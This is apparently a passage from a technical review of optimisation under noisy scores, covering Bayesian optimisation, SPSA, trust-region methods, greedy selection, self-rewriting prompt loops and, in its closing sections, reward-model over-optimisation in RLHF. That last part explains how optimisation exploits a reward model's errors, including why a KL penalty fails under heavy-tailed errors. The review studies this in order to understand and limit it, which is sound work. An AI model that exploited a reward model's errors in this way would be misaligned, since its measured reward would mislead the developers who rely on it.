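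Several methods account for noise when choosing the next point to evaluate. Noisy expected improvement uses the Gaussian process to draw many plausible sets of true values for the tested points, then averages the expected improvement over them. Re-interpolation fits a smooth surface to the noisy scores, then treats its predictions at the tested points as exact. The knowledge gradient estimates how much one more evaluation would raise the highest predicted mean anywhere, so scoring an old point again can be worthwhile. Suppose one option is known to have a value of 10, and another has a predicted mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. An exact evaluation of the second would raise the highest predicted mean by 0.40 on average. If the evaluation had noise with a standard deviation of 3, the average increase would be 0.13, because a noisy score would move the prediction less.

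*Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) treats the number of repeats per point, the definition of B and the final recommendation as one design problem when the noise varies and its size is unknown. For a very smooth objective, the upper bound on the resulting method's shortfall from the optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the budget, so halving the bound takes about four times as many evaluations. SPSA's rate implies that halving the shortfall takes only about 2.8 times as many, but that rate applies to an objective with a single valley. Both rates describe behaviour at large budgets, so they give little guidance for a budget of 200 evaluations.

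Mia, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared other researchers' rules for choosing each batch of points on a small budget, in *Choosing a suitable acquisition function for batch Bayesian optimization*. They ran each rule from 99 different sets of 24 starting points and then added 50 batches of four, for 224 evaluations per run. One test function, Hartmann, has six variables and two peaks whose heights differ by 3.6% of the function's range. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1% to 20% of that range. At most of these noise levels, a single score at each peak is poor evidence of which is higher.

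The upper confidence bound rule favours points where the predicted mean plus a multiple of the uncertainty is high. Two versions of it did well without noise. One picks the four points of a batch in turn, and the other, qUCB, picks them jointly by random simulation. On the Hartmann function with noise, qUCB converged faster than the one-at-a-time version and depended less on the starting points. So did two joint versions of expected improvement, one of them designed for noise.

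Expected improvement did badly on the other test function, Ackley, which is nearly flat except for a sharp peak that occupies 0.08% of the space. Its final error averaged 56% of the function's range, compared with 3% for qUCB. Mia and colleagues recommend qUCB as the default for up to six variables when the searcher knows nothing about the objective or the noise. However, they tested Ackley only without noise, and ran the one-at-a-time version in a different software package, which may account for some of the difference.

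The choice of software package can affect results under noise. In *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025), BoTorch solved more of 12 noisy test problems on small budgets than either GPyOpt or BayesOpt.

### A comparison on 15 problems

*Comparing the Finite-Time Performance of Simulation-Optimization Algorithms* (Dong, Eckman and colleagues, 2017) compared different families of methods, whereas Mia and colleagues compared versions of one method. It used 15 problems, 12 of them from SimOpt, a public library of simulation-optimisation problems. Dong and colleagues tested SPSA, Nelder-Mead with corrections for noise, and two versions of STRONG, one of which fits only planes. Their baselines were random search and a finite-difference method that restarts from a random point when it gets stuck. Each solver ran 30 times per problem and simulated every candidate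 30 times. They then simulated the chosen solutions again, so lucky scores during the search didn't count. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Variables | Did best | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News vendor | 1 | All reached good solutions | SPSA, in occasional runs |
| 25 separate local optima | 2 | Random search | Local methods without restarts |
| Siting ambulances or facilities | 4–6 | Nelder-Mead, then random search | STRONG |
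| Plateaus with one narrow valley | 10 | Random search | Gradient methods |
| Project scheduling | 13 | Nelder-Mead, plane-only STRONG | SPSA |
| Rosenbrock's curved valley | 40 | Nelder-Mead, SPSA | Random search |

Nelder-Mead was the most consistent solver, and Dong and colleagues call its performance the most important observation of the study. SPSA did poorly on most of the problems, including those with 10 to 13 variables. On some of them, its median result was competitive but a few very poor runs worsened its average, which suggests that someone who can do several runs should not judge it by a single one. The plane-only version of STRONG did at least as well as the full version, so the extra simulations for fitting a bowl were not worthwhile.

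On the plateau problem, the true slope is almost zero nearly everywhere, so a gradient estimate is mostly noise. Random search is unaffected because it never estimates a slope. Some of the finite-difference method's failures had little to do with noise. On one inventory problem, for example, it took a large first step from a steep slope onto a flat one and then moved back slowly.

Using 30 runs for every candidate probably favoured Nelder-Mead. It reduces the noise more than fivefold, which helps a method that relies on ranking a few points. It also means that one SPSA gradient takes 60 runs instead of 2, although SPSA can work with rough gradient estimates. Most of the problems had few variables, and Dong and colleagues warn that the results could change with more. Their comparison didn't include Bayesian optimisation or CMA-ES.

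### ASTRO-DF and its successors on SimOpt

Later SimOpt results look much better for trust regions, but they come from the methods' developers. Ha and Shashaani ran their refined ASTRO-DF 20 times on each of 60 problems. After using 30% of the budget, it came within 10% of the optimum on more than 80% of the problems, well ahead of the other solvers tested. Short pilot runs set its starting radius and the scale of its sampling rule for each problem, which may have protected it from the bad settings that hurt SPSA in the earlier comparison.

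Ha and Mueller (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling*, show how ASTRO-DF can still fail. On an inventory problem with two variables, it moved only from (500, 1000) to about (504, 1089) in 1,000 simulation runs, because its trust region had shrunk around a false dip created by noise. Their extension, ASTRO-MFDF, also uses shorter simulations where these have recently led to real improvements, and it reached (1278, 1572) from the same start. It converged faster than either ASTRO-DF or Nelder-Mead on most of 20 versions of the inventory problem.

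Amici and colleagues' version of ASTRO-DF, called SASTRO-DF, divides the range of the random inputs into equal parts and samples from each. For the vendor with 90 papers, simulating ten days, one from each tenth of the demand range, gives a mean profit with a standard error of 2.9, compared with 19 for ten days sampled in the ordinary way. Each additional random input multiplies the number of parts, and the proven advantage holds for up to three inputs. In their own tests, SASTRO-DF did much better than ordinary ASTRO-DF on simple portfolio problems with small budgets.

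*Adaptive Sampling Trust Region Optimization for Derivative-free Stochastic Functions* (2026) extends the method to problems with exact constraints, such as a fixed total cost. On the 13-variable scheduling problem, every run shortened the project and met the cost limit to within the chosen tolerance. The paper does not compare the method with other solvers or claim that it outperforms them.

### What predicts the winner

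The number of variables matters most for methods that sample the space at random. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and good solutions fill a box with sides of 0.2, a random point lands in the box 4% of the time with two variables and about once in ten million tries with ten. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) notes that the basic method has no settings to tune, so it is a useful baseline for small problems.

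Local methods also become less reliable in higher dimensions, but at different rates. In *Optimization Strategies for Variational Quantum Algorithms in Noisy Landscapes* (2025), success rates fell as the number of circuit settings grew, to about 50% for SPSA and 20% for COBYLA, a local method that fits linear models to the objective. Nelder-Mead succeeded on the 40-variable problem in 2017, but *A Review of Variational Quantum Algorithms* (2026) calls it slow and unreliable in higher dimensions. The 2017 result comes from a single function, with 30 runs per score, and is weak support for using Nelder-Mead on other large problems.

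Smooth objectives favour methods that fit a slope or a surface. In *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026), Bayesian optimisation converged closely in 99% of runs on two simple landscapes, one with 20 variables, and took 50% to 71% less time than the paper's proposed CMA-ES variant. It converged in only 90% of runs on Rosenbrock's valley and 42% on Levy's function, which has many local optima, and took about six times as long as the variant on these two functions. The results that favour Bayesian optimisation are more convincing, since they go against the paper's own method.

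When a simulator's structure is known, it may be possible to compute exact gradients. A method by He gets them from the planning problems that the simulated firms solve. In He's own tests, it matched or beat the final results of finite differences, SPSA and two Gaussian-process methods on all six problems.

Restarts or a broad population work better when the objective has many local optima. *Adaptive Differential Evolution and Multistart Search for Noisy QAOA Optimization* (2026) tested optimisers on four noisy quantum-circuit problems with 30,000 evaluations per run. SPSA's chosen solutions had the lowest median error on one problem, 0.044. On the three more rugged problems, its median errors were 0.126, 0.112 and 0.069, while those of a version of differential evolution were 0.032, 0.025 and 0.041. Differential evolution did better than one would expect of a method that compares single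 scores, though CMA-ES with restarts had the best average rank across problems and budgets.

If each evaluation requires a laboratory experiment or a day of computing, the searcher may have a few hundred at most, and Bayesian optimisation makes good use of them. It slows down as data accumulate, because the time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points. When simulations are fast and the searcher can run tens of thousands, a trust-region method, SPSA or CMA-ES is usually more practical.

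The scores recorded during a noisy search are a poor guide to which of these methods found the best solution. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) compares ways to tune a particle accelerator. Nelder-Mead seemed to find the best settings fastest, but when the researchers evaluated each method's solution ten more times, it fell to third place, behind two of their own versions of Bayesian optimisation that took smaller steps. They concluded that Nelder-Mead had been following noise. Standard Bayesian optimisation came last because it spent too long exploring.

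## How greedy should selection be when scores are noisy?

A search that runs for many rounds usually keeps a current best candidate, the incumbent, and decides each round whether to replace it. The greediest common rule, elitism, keeps the incumbent until another candidate scores higher. With exact scores this is safe, because the search can never lose its best solution. With noisy scores, the incumbent's score is usually too high, as in the one-round winner's curse. If the search stores that score, the overestimate carries over into later rounds.

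Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the incumbent's stored score is 2 points too high. A candidate that is truly 1 point better beats it only 16% of the time. The candidate that eventually replaces it usually has an inflated score too, so the score to beat keeps rising. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, simulated such a search with noise as large as the spread of true quality among unselected candidates. The stored score was too high by 1.98 noise standard deviations after 32 evaluations, by 2.89 after 512 and by 3.62 after 8,192.

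### Re-scoring the incumbent

One remedy is to rescore the incumbent at every comparison, so that a lucky score lasts only one round. The table shows how often a new candidate replaces the incumbent under this rule and three others, again with noise of 1.

| Rule | New candidate 1 point worse | Equally good | 1 point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored score, 2 points too high | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
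| Both scored afresh | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Both scored afresh, margin of 2 points | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| Both scored afresh, four times each | 8% | 50% | 92% |

Re-scoring lets in worse candidates as well as better ones. The better candidate gets through over a hundred times as often as the worse one with the stale score, but only about three times as often with fresh scores.

*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) describes how noise can ruin a greedy search by letting worse solutions that look better replace truly better ones. It analyses a simple algorithm that keeps one string of n bits, mutates it and re-scores both versions. The noise sometimes causes an evaluation to score a copy with one bit flipped instead of the string itself. Even on the easiest problem, the running time stays manageable only if the probability of such an error is at most proportional to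 log(n)/n. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) cites an even stricter limit for another problem, log(n)/n². For 100 bits, the two expressions are about 5% and 0.05%, though the theory doesn't specify the constants that multiply them. The 2024 paper then finds that the same algorithm is significantly more robust when it ignores the noise and keeps the parent's first score instead of re-scoring it.

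The type of noise probably helps here. An inflated score is the exact score of a string one bit away, so a single correct mutation can match it. With normally distributed errors, there may be no string one bit away whose exact score matches the inflated one.

In Li's simulations, which used normal errors, storing scores still worked better than re-scoring. With noise as large as the spread of true quality, the search with stored scores reached a true quality of 0.74 after 32 evaluations, 2.03 after 512 and 3.52 after 8,192. The search with re-scoring reached 0.61, 1.17 and 1.14. It stopped improving because it kept accepting worse candidates. Each of its comparisons also took two evaluations instead of one.

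The advantage disappeared when Li tried both rules on a real task. A language model rewrote a short program that packs arriving items into bins, and each score was the program's average result on a random sample of packing problems. Within 400 evaluations, the two rules produced programs of similar true quality. But with one packing problem per score, the stored score was too high by 0.015, about three times the gain in true quality when each score used 64 problems. In the second half of the runs, searches with stored scores accepted at most 1.5 new programs on average, while searches that re-scored accepted 5.5 to 13.

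Li attributes the benefit of re-scoring to testing parent and child on the same packing problems, so that differences in difficulty cancel, as with common random numbers. This reduced the noise in a comparison from 0.0116 to 0.0062. Li did not test this explanation directly by re-scoring the two programs on different problems. If the explanation is right, re-scoring is most useful when the searcher can give both candidates the same test.

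### Margins, non-elitist selection and averaged parents

Another remedy, which *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* calls threshold selection, is to accept a new candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a minimum margin. A margin has much the same effect as a stale score, but the searcher chooses the margin's size, and it doesn't grow during the search. According to the 2013 paper, margins had improved single steps on some problems, but nobody knew whether they shortened whole searches. For a single decision, the shrinkage formula given earlier gives the right margin, which is large if most proposals are harmful and differ little from one another, and zero if proposals are neutral on average.

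Non-elitist selection discards the parent after every round and continues from the best of its children. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) compares this with letting the parent compete against its children. Keeping the parent could do harm, because a parent scored too low can lose to a worse child and one scored too high can block a better child. In 100 runs per problem size on noisy OneMax, however, the two versions took almost equally long. When there are many children, some are usually exact copies of the parent, so discarding the parent loses nothing. A language model's rewrites and steps in continuous variables almost never reproduce the parent, so if the parent is discarded, a round in which every child is worse sets the search back.

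A search can also keep several parents, so that one unlucky score is less likely to eliminate the best candidate. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) shows that the benefit depends on the noise. In a favourable case, the risk of discarding the best solution falls exponentially as parents are added, but under other noise the search takes exponentially long even with many parents. The paper also constructs a case where repeated scoring fails. With 100-bit strings, two candidates differ by 0.02, while the noise in their difference is at least 141. The better one can still lose at least 7% of the time after each is scored 250,000 times.

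For continuous variables, averaging the best candidates works better than moving to the top scorer. Arnold and Beyer's formula for the noisy sphere, from the section on evolutionary methods, gives the noise level at which progress stops. With 100 variables and 40 candidates per generation, a search that moves to the top scorer stops improving once the noise exceeds roughly 9% of the current objective value. Averaging the ten best raises this limit to roughly 50%. Searches over text can't do this, because averaging two programs or two sets of instructions usually makes no sense.

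### Noise as a temperature

A rule that always picks the higher of two scores looks as greedy as possible, but noise makes it less so. If the true values differ by D and each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation t, the better candidate wins with probability

Φ(D/(√2·t)).

Suppose two candidates differ in true quality by D = 0.5, and each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation t = 1. The better candidate then gets the higher score with probability 0.64. Averaging four scores per candidate halves the standard deviation of the noise and raises this probability to 0.76.

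Physicists and computer scientists often describe soft selection by a temperature. The better option wins with odds of e^(βD) to 1, where β is the inverse of the temperature, so it nearly always wins at low temperatures and the choice is almost random at high ones. For normal noise, Li derives β = 2/(√π·t), or about 1.13/t. In the example, e^(0.56) gives odds of 1.76 to 1, which matches 0.64 against 0.36. The formula is accurate only when the gap D is small compared with the noise. For D = 3, it gives odds of 30 to 1, but the true odds are about 58 to 1.

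A search that re-scores its candidates under noise will mistakenly accept some worse ones, much as simulated annealing does by design. Scoring each candidate more times as the search goes on has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Li uses this idea to predict where a long search will level off. The theory assumes that the search re-scores both candidates in every round, that mutations are small, and that mutation is reversible, meaning that without selection it would change A into B as often as B into A. Mutation without selection eventually settles into some distribution of candidates. Selection under noise then multiplies each candidate's share of that distribution by a factor proportional to e^(βf), where f is its true quality. If quality in the unselected distribution is normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀, the search levels off at an average of

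μ₀ + β·s₀².

Suppose that repeated rewriting without selection would produce instructions with a mean accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each score has 10 points of noise. The search then levels off at about 62.8%. Using four times as many test questions halves the noise and raises the level to 65.6%. Raising it further requires more precise scores or a better source of rewrites, because more rounds have no effect on it.

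Li tested these predictions in seven settings, six with bin packing and one with the travelling salesman problem. In each, Li took the unselected distribution from runs that accepted every rewrite, and fixed the predictions before starting the searches. More precise scores led to better programs in six of the seven settings, but any theory of noisy selection would predict that.

The predicted levels were wrong. In bin packing, the search achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain over unselected rewriting when the language model edited the existing program, and 109% to 119% when it wrote new programs. The travelling-salesman results varied too much between runs to test the predictions precisely.

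Further tests didn't explain the errors. In bin packing, the shortfall was larger when a child's quality depended strongly on its parent's. Tests in two new settings confirmed the direction of this relationship, but after Li corrected the statistics, one of them no longer confirmed its size. Searches that began with a program better than the predicted level fell below that level in all four planned comparisons and were still below it after 300 steps. Searches from different starting programs had not reached a common level by then, so a single search that has levelled off may still be far from its long-run average.

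The method failed in the opposite direction, predicting too low, when Li applied it to instructions for counting letters in lists of words. With four test questions per comparison, small edits reached 76% accuracy, against a predicted 47%. Bolder rewrites reached 78%, against a predicted 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The unselected instructions got much worse in the early rounds, so the late sample used for the predictions contained few good ones. The temperature formula therefore describes a single comparison well but isn't a reliable way to forecast what a language model's search will achieve.

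### Self-improvement loops

In Hu and Tang's loops, a language model rewrites its own instructions, and each round adopts the best of four rewrites if it beats the current version. Their Gaussian model includes a separate error for each rewrite and an error shared by all four, because all four are compared with the same current version.

Adopting rewrites only when they score higher makes the overstatement worse. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 8 points. The rewrite looks like an improvement only 16% of the time, but when it does, the measured gain averages 4 points.

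If every rewrite is slightly harmful and each round uses new questions, greedy selection makes the instructions steadily worse, even though every change it accepts appears to be an improvement. Suppose each round tests four rewrites, each of which lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement errors are independent. With 16 questions, the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, so at least one rewrite looks better than the current instructions in 87% of rounds, and accuracy falls by about 1.7 points per round. With 256 questions, the standard deviation is 2 points, and accuracy still falls by about 1 point per round.

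Most real loops reuse the same questions, so every later rewrite has to beat a score that includes the incumbent's good luck on those questions. This has the same effect as requiring a margin, and Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites adopted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted. For rewrites adopted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same questions, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model with fresh questions. This smaller excess is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it.

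Hu and Tang then tested whether stricter acceptance rules would help. McNemar's test requires statistically significant evidence that the best rewrite beats the incumbent. Select-then-confirm chooses a rewrite on half the questions and requires it to win on the other half. The Bayes gate shrinks the measured gains using results from a pilot study and accepts the best rewrite only if its measured and corrected gains are both positive. They registered their plan in advance and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings, for 20 rounds per run, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 600 unused questions when the loops selected on 16 questions.

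| Task and model size | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, 1.5B | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| Classifying questions, 7B | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| Banking queries, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across all settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. The greedy loops adopted 69 rewrites in 32 runs, and 19 of those rewrites lowered accuracy. Only three rewrites passed McNemar's test in its 32 runs, so using the test avoided the harmful rewrites but also missed most of the improvement.

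The starting point probably favoured greedy acceptance. Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, and in pilot runs on question classification, 75% to 100% of first rewrites improved on it. When Hu and Tang started loops from a competent instruction instead, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the prompts had much less room to improve. In the four planned runs per task, greedy loops with 16 questions showed measured gains of 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on banking queries, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points and the true gains were 4.3 and 1.8. They didn't try the stricter rules from these starting points, where there were the most mistaken acceptances to prevent.

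More precise scores helped some optimisers but not others. On question classification, selecting on 256 questions instead of 16 raised the greedy loops' true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but took 16 times as many evaluations. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of instructions, gained 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. GEPA gained no more with 256 questions than with 16 when both versions had the same number of evaluations. It could build 91 candidate programs with 16 questions but only 9 with 256, and the wider search made up for the noisier scores.

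### Noisy fitness in program search

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to design small pipelines in which language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write code, run it and try to fix the errors. The algorithm kept a population of 20 pipelines and copied the best two unchanged into the next generation. To save time, it tested each pipeline on 25 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. For a pipeline that solves 60% of problems, the resulting score has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

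McAndrews compared single runs on all 164 problems with averages over five runs. The averages were 5% to 7% lower. The evolved pipeline fell from 106 solved problems to 98.2, two hand-built pipelines fell from 101 to 93.6 and from 99 to 94.0, and a single model without a pipeline fell from 82 to 76.6.

McAndrews concludes that evolution with a single evaluation selects lucky pipelines. The drops from single results to averages are weak evidence for this, because three of the four systems didn't come from the evolutionary search and fell about as much as the one that did. All four single results were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above their averages, which is unlikely for ordinary single runs, so these runs may have been unusually good. But the scores during the search were a poor guide to later performance. One evolved pipeline solved 22 of its 25 problems and later averaged 93.8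 of 164, while another solved 21 of 25 and averaged 98.2.

McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per pipeline or switching off random sampling. Switching off sampling makes scores repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, as with language-model judges. The search that ran without sampling produced the weakest of the three evolved pipelines, which averaged 89.8, although that average came from runs with sampling switched back on.

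Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, to design activation probes. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. Validation error dropped sharply early on, but the researchers believe much of this drop came from lucky random seeds in training, because the designs improved less on the test data than it had suggested. They reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds per evaluation.

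A lucky seed can be worth keeping when choosing a finished probe, whose weights stay fixed, but not when choosing a design, because the luck disappears when the probe is retrained. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. On average, its test error was 0.008 lower than the median seed's. The choice of design mattered more. With median seeds, the best design had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

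### When greedy selection works best

How greedy the rule "keep it if it scores better" is depends on how the system scores candidates. With stored scores or reused questions, the rule is strict because a new candidate has to beat a score inflated by luck. The rule is more lenient when both candidates get fresh scores, and it can then lose good solutions. Requiring a new candidate to win by a margin therefore makes more sense with fresh scores than when the incumbent's score is already inflated.

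How strict selection should be also depends on the size of the available improvements. If the first few rewrites are likely to add 10 points, a strict test on 16 questions rejects too many of them. Once the remaining improvements are worth only 1 or 2 points, 16 questions are too few to distinguish them from harmful changes, and it is more useful to get less noisy scores or stop searching.

Greedy selection also suits a search that is about to end, if it uses corrected estimates instead of raw scores. Suppose candidates' true values have a prior mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2. Candidate A has averaged 10 over ten scores, and candidate B has a single score of 12. Shrinking these towards the prior mean gives estimates of 9.4 for A and 8.8 for B, so A is the better final choice. B's true value is less certain, which would make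 it worth testing again if many evaluations remained, but is no reason to choose it when none do.

Bayesian optimisation makes this kind of correction automatically, so a greedy version would test the point with the highest predicted mean and ignore the uncertainty. This can help on small budgets, because exploration is useful only if enough evaluations remain to use what it reveals. In the previous section's comparisons, standard Bayesian optimisation explored for too long on the accelerator, but expected improvement often missed Ackley's narrow peak, which qUCB found. These results support exploring less on smooth problems with small budgets, but they don't support removing exploration entirely, because neither comparison included a purely greedy rule.

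## What changes when the errors belong to a fixed reward model?

Most of the remedies so far work only when each evaluation has fresh noise. With a trained reward model, averaging repeats, re-scoring the incumbent and re-testing the winner all reproduce the same error. The searcher has to improve the reward model or limit how hard the search optimises against it.

### Repeats no longer help

In the example with 100 evaluations, the candidates' true values and the fresh noise both had a standard deviation of 1, and scoring each candidate twice worked slightly better than scoring it once. If the error is instead fixed, with the same standard deviation, the winner's expected true value is m(k)/√2 for k candidates, however often the searcher scores each one. The table compares these two cases with a third in which each score contains both errors, as when a language-model judge has stable biases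 and also varies between calls.

| Candidates × repeats | Fresh noise only | Fixed error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.76 | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.47 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

If the only error is fixed, scoring a candidate again adds no information. If fixed error and fresh noise have equal variance, one score per candidate is still best, because a second score halves the variance of the fresh noise but removes only a quarter of the total error variance. Repeats are worthwhile only if the fresh noise is much larger than the fixed error. With fresh noise of 3 and a fixed error of 1, 25 candidates with four scores each give 0.95, compared with 0.76 for 100 candidates with one score each.

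These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality. If a reward model overrates long answers and the longest ones are mostly padding, its largest errors fall on poor answers, and a larger search can select a worse answer.

### Refreshing the score during the search

Engineers have long worked with fixed errors, because they often replace a slow simulation with a fitted model, or surrogate. The usual remedy is to keep running the true simulation during the search. Bayesian optimisation does this at every step. If the surrogate overestimates the score at a point, the search evaluates that point, gets a lower score than predicted and refits the surrogate.

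Evolutionary algorithms that use a surrogate model usually evaluate only some candidates with the true simulation. In the studies that Jin and Branke review, checking the candidates that the surrogate ranked highest worked better than checking random ones, and combining predicted quality with uncertainty worked better than using either alone. One study found that the search reliably converged to the right place only when more than half of all evaluations used the true function. In another, 30% was enough in most cases when the algorithm grouped similar candidates and checked one from each group.

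A standard RLHF run uses no true evaluations during the search. As the language model changes, its responses become less and less like those in the reward model's training data. In iterated RLHF, developers instead pause training at intervals, collect comparisons of the current model's responses and train a new reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this remedy with small open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the reward model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

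In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the reward model on pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it four times as much data. Using only the latest round's comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still improved greatly on the first round. Part of the benefit therefore comes from comparisons of the responses that the optimiser now produces.

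The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. A new reward model couldn't repair a language model that had already over-optimised. Runs that restarted from the original language model each round were the most robust. Runs that continued from the previous round's model over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

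Wolf and colleagues found the same benefit from true evaluations as the surrogate studies did, but the final check is harder in RLHF. An engineer's search ends with one design, which the engineer can verify with a few more simulations. A language model has to answer prompts nobody has seen yet, so developers can check only a sample of its responses.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the method of using a gold model in place of annotators, because measuring small changes in quality with human labels would have taken too many of them. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted one formula for each way of optimising:

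best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α sets the initial slope, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both differ between the two methods and may depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data.

Independent, normally distributed errors would produce the straight part of the curve. If no responses tie, best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, so d is 1.18 for 10 responses, 1.90 for 100 and 2.87 for 10,000. In the Gaussian model with equal spreads of quality and error, the winner's true value is 1.09, 1.77 and 2.72 for the same values of N, or 0.92 to 0.95 times d. A positive β therefore means the reward model's errors break the Gaussian model's assumptions.

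For best-of-N, the fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses. At 8,192 responses, the gain is only 2% below its peak, and the curve returns to zero only at about 200 billion responses. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. A long training run can reach such distances, as the first-round collapse in Wolf and colleagues' experiment shows.

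*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that, in the 2022 experiments, larger reward models led to higher gold scores, but the size of the language model made little difference. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried only two language model sizes.

 

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites a later result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. That result concerns direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

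*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are treated as the truth. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is well established, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as consistent across methods and model sizes. The exact formula is less certain, so using one fitted to small divergences to predict results at large ones is risky.

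### Why true reward can fall instead of levelling off

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the shape of the best-of-N curve by looking at the responses with the highest scores. Let u be the share of possible responses to a prompt that score lower than a given one, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that position. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

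V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) shifts towards the top scores. With 64 responses, the chosen one has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. A larger N can lower the true reward only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises.

Suppose Q(u) = u for the lowest-scoring 99% of responses, so higher scores mean better responses, but the top-scoring 1% have an average true reward of 0.3. A random response averages 0.49. Best-of-N peaks at 0.84 with 12 responses, drops to 0.65 with 64 and reaches 0.35 with 256, which is worse than choosing at random. Accuracy averaged over all responses would barely reveal the problem, because it affects only one response in a hundred.

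Whether Q falls at the top depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Suppose good responses have a true reward of 1, bad ones have a true reward of 0, and the reward model adds an error of scale 1. The table shows how many times more likely a good response is than a bad one to get a given score.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
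| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, a very high score is strong evidence of a good response, so best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the evidence stops getting stronger and the true reward levels off. With heavy-tailed errors such as Cauchy, an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error, so the true reward rises at first but eventually returns to that of a random response. Gui and colleagues prove these limits for bounded true rewards and errors that are independent of quality.

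If the errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones, best-of-N can do worse than random selection, even with normally distributed errors. This is an extreme version of the earlier example, where the noisier half of the candidates came to dominate. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the true reward fell even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

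A penalty on the KL divergence also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one response in a billion has an error of a million points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 points to the average proxy reward, but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. The model responds as before the other 99.9% of the time, so true quality hardly changes. If the errors were normal, a one-in-a-billion error would be about six standard deviations, and the same shift would add only 0.006 standard deviations to the average.

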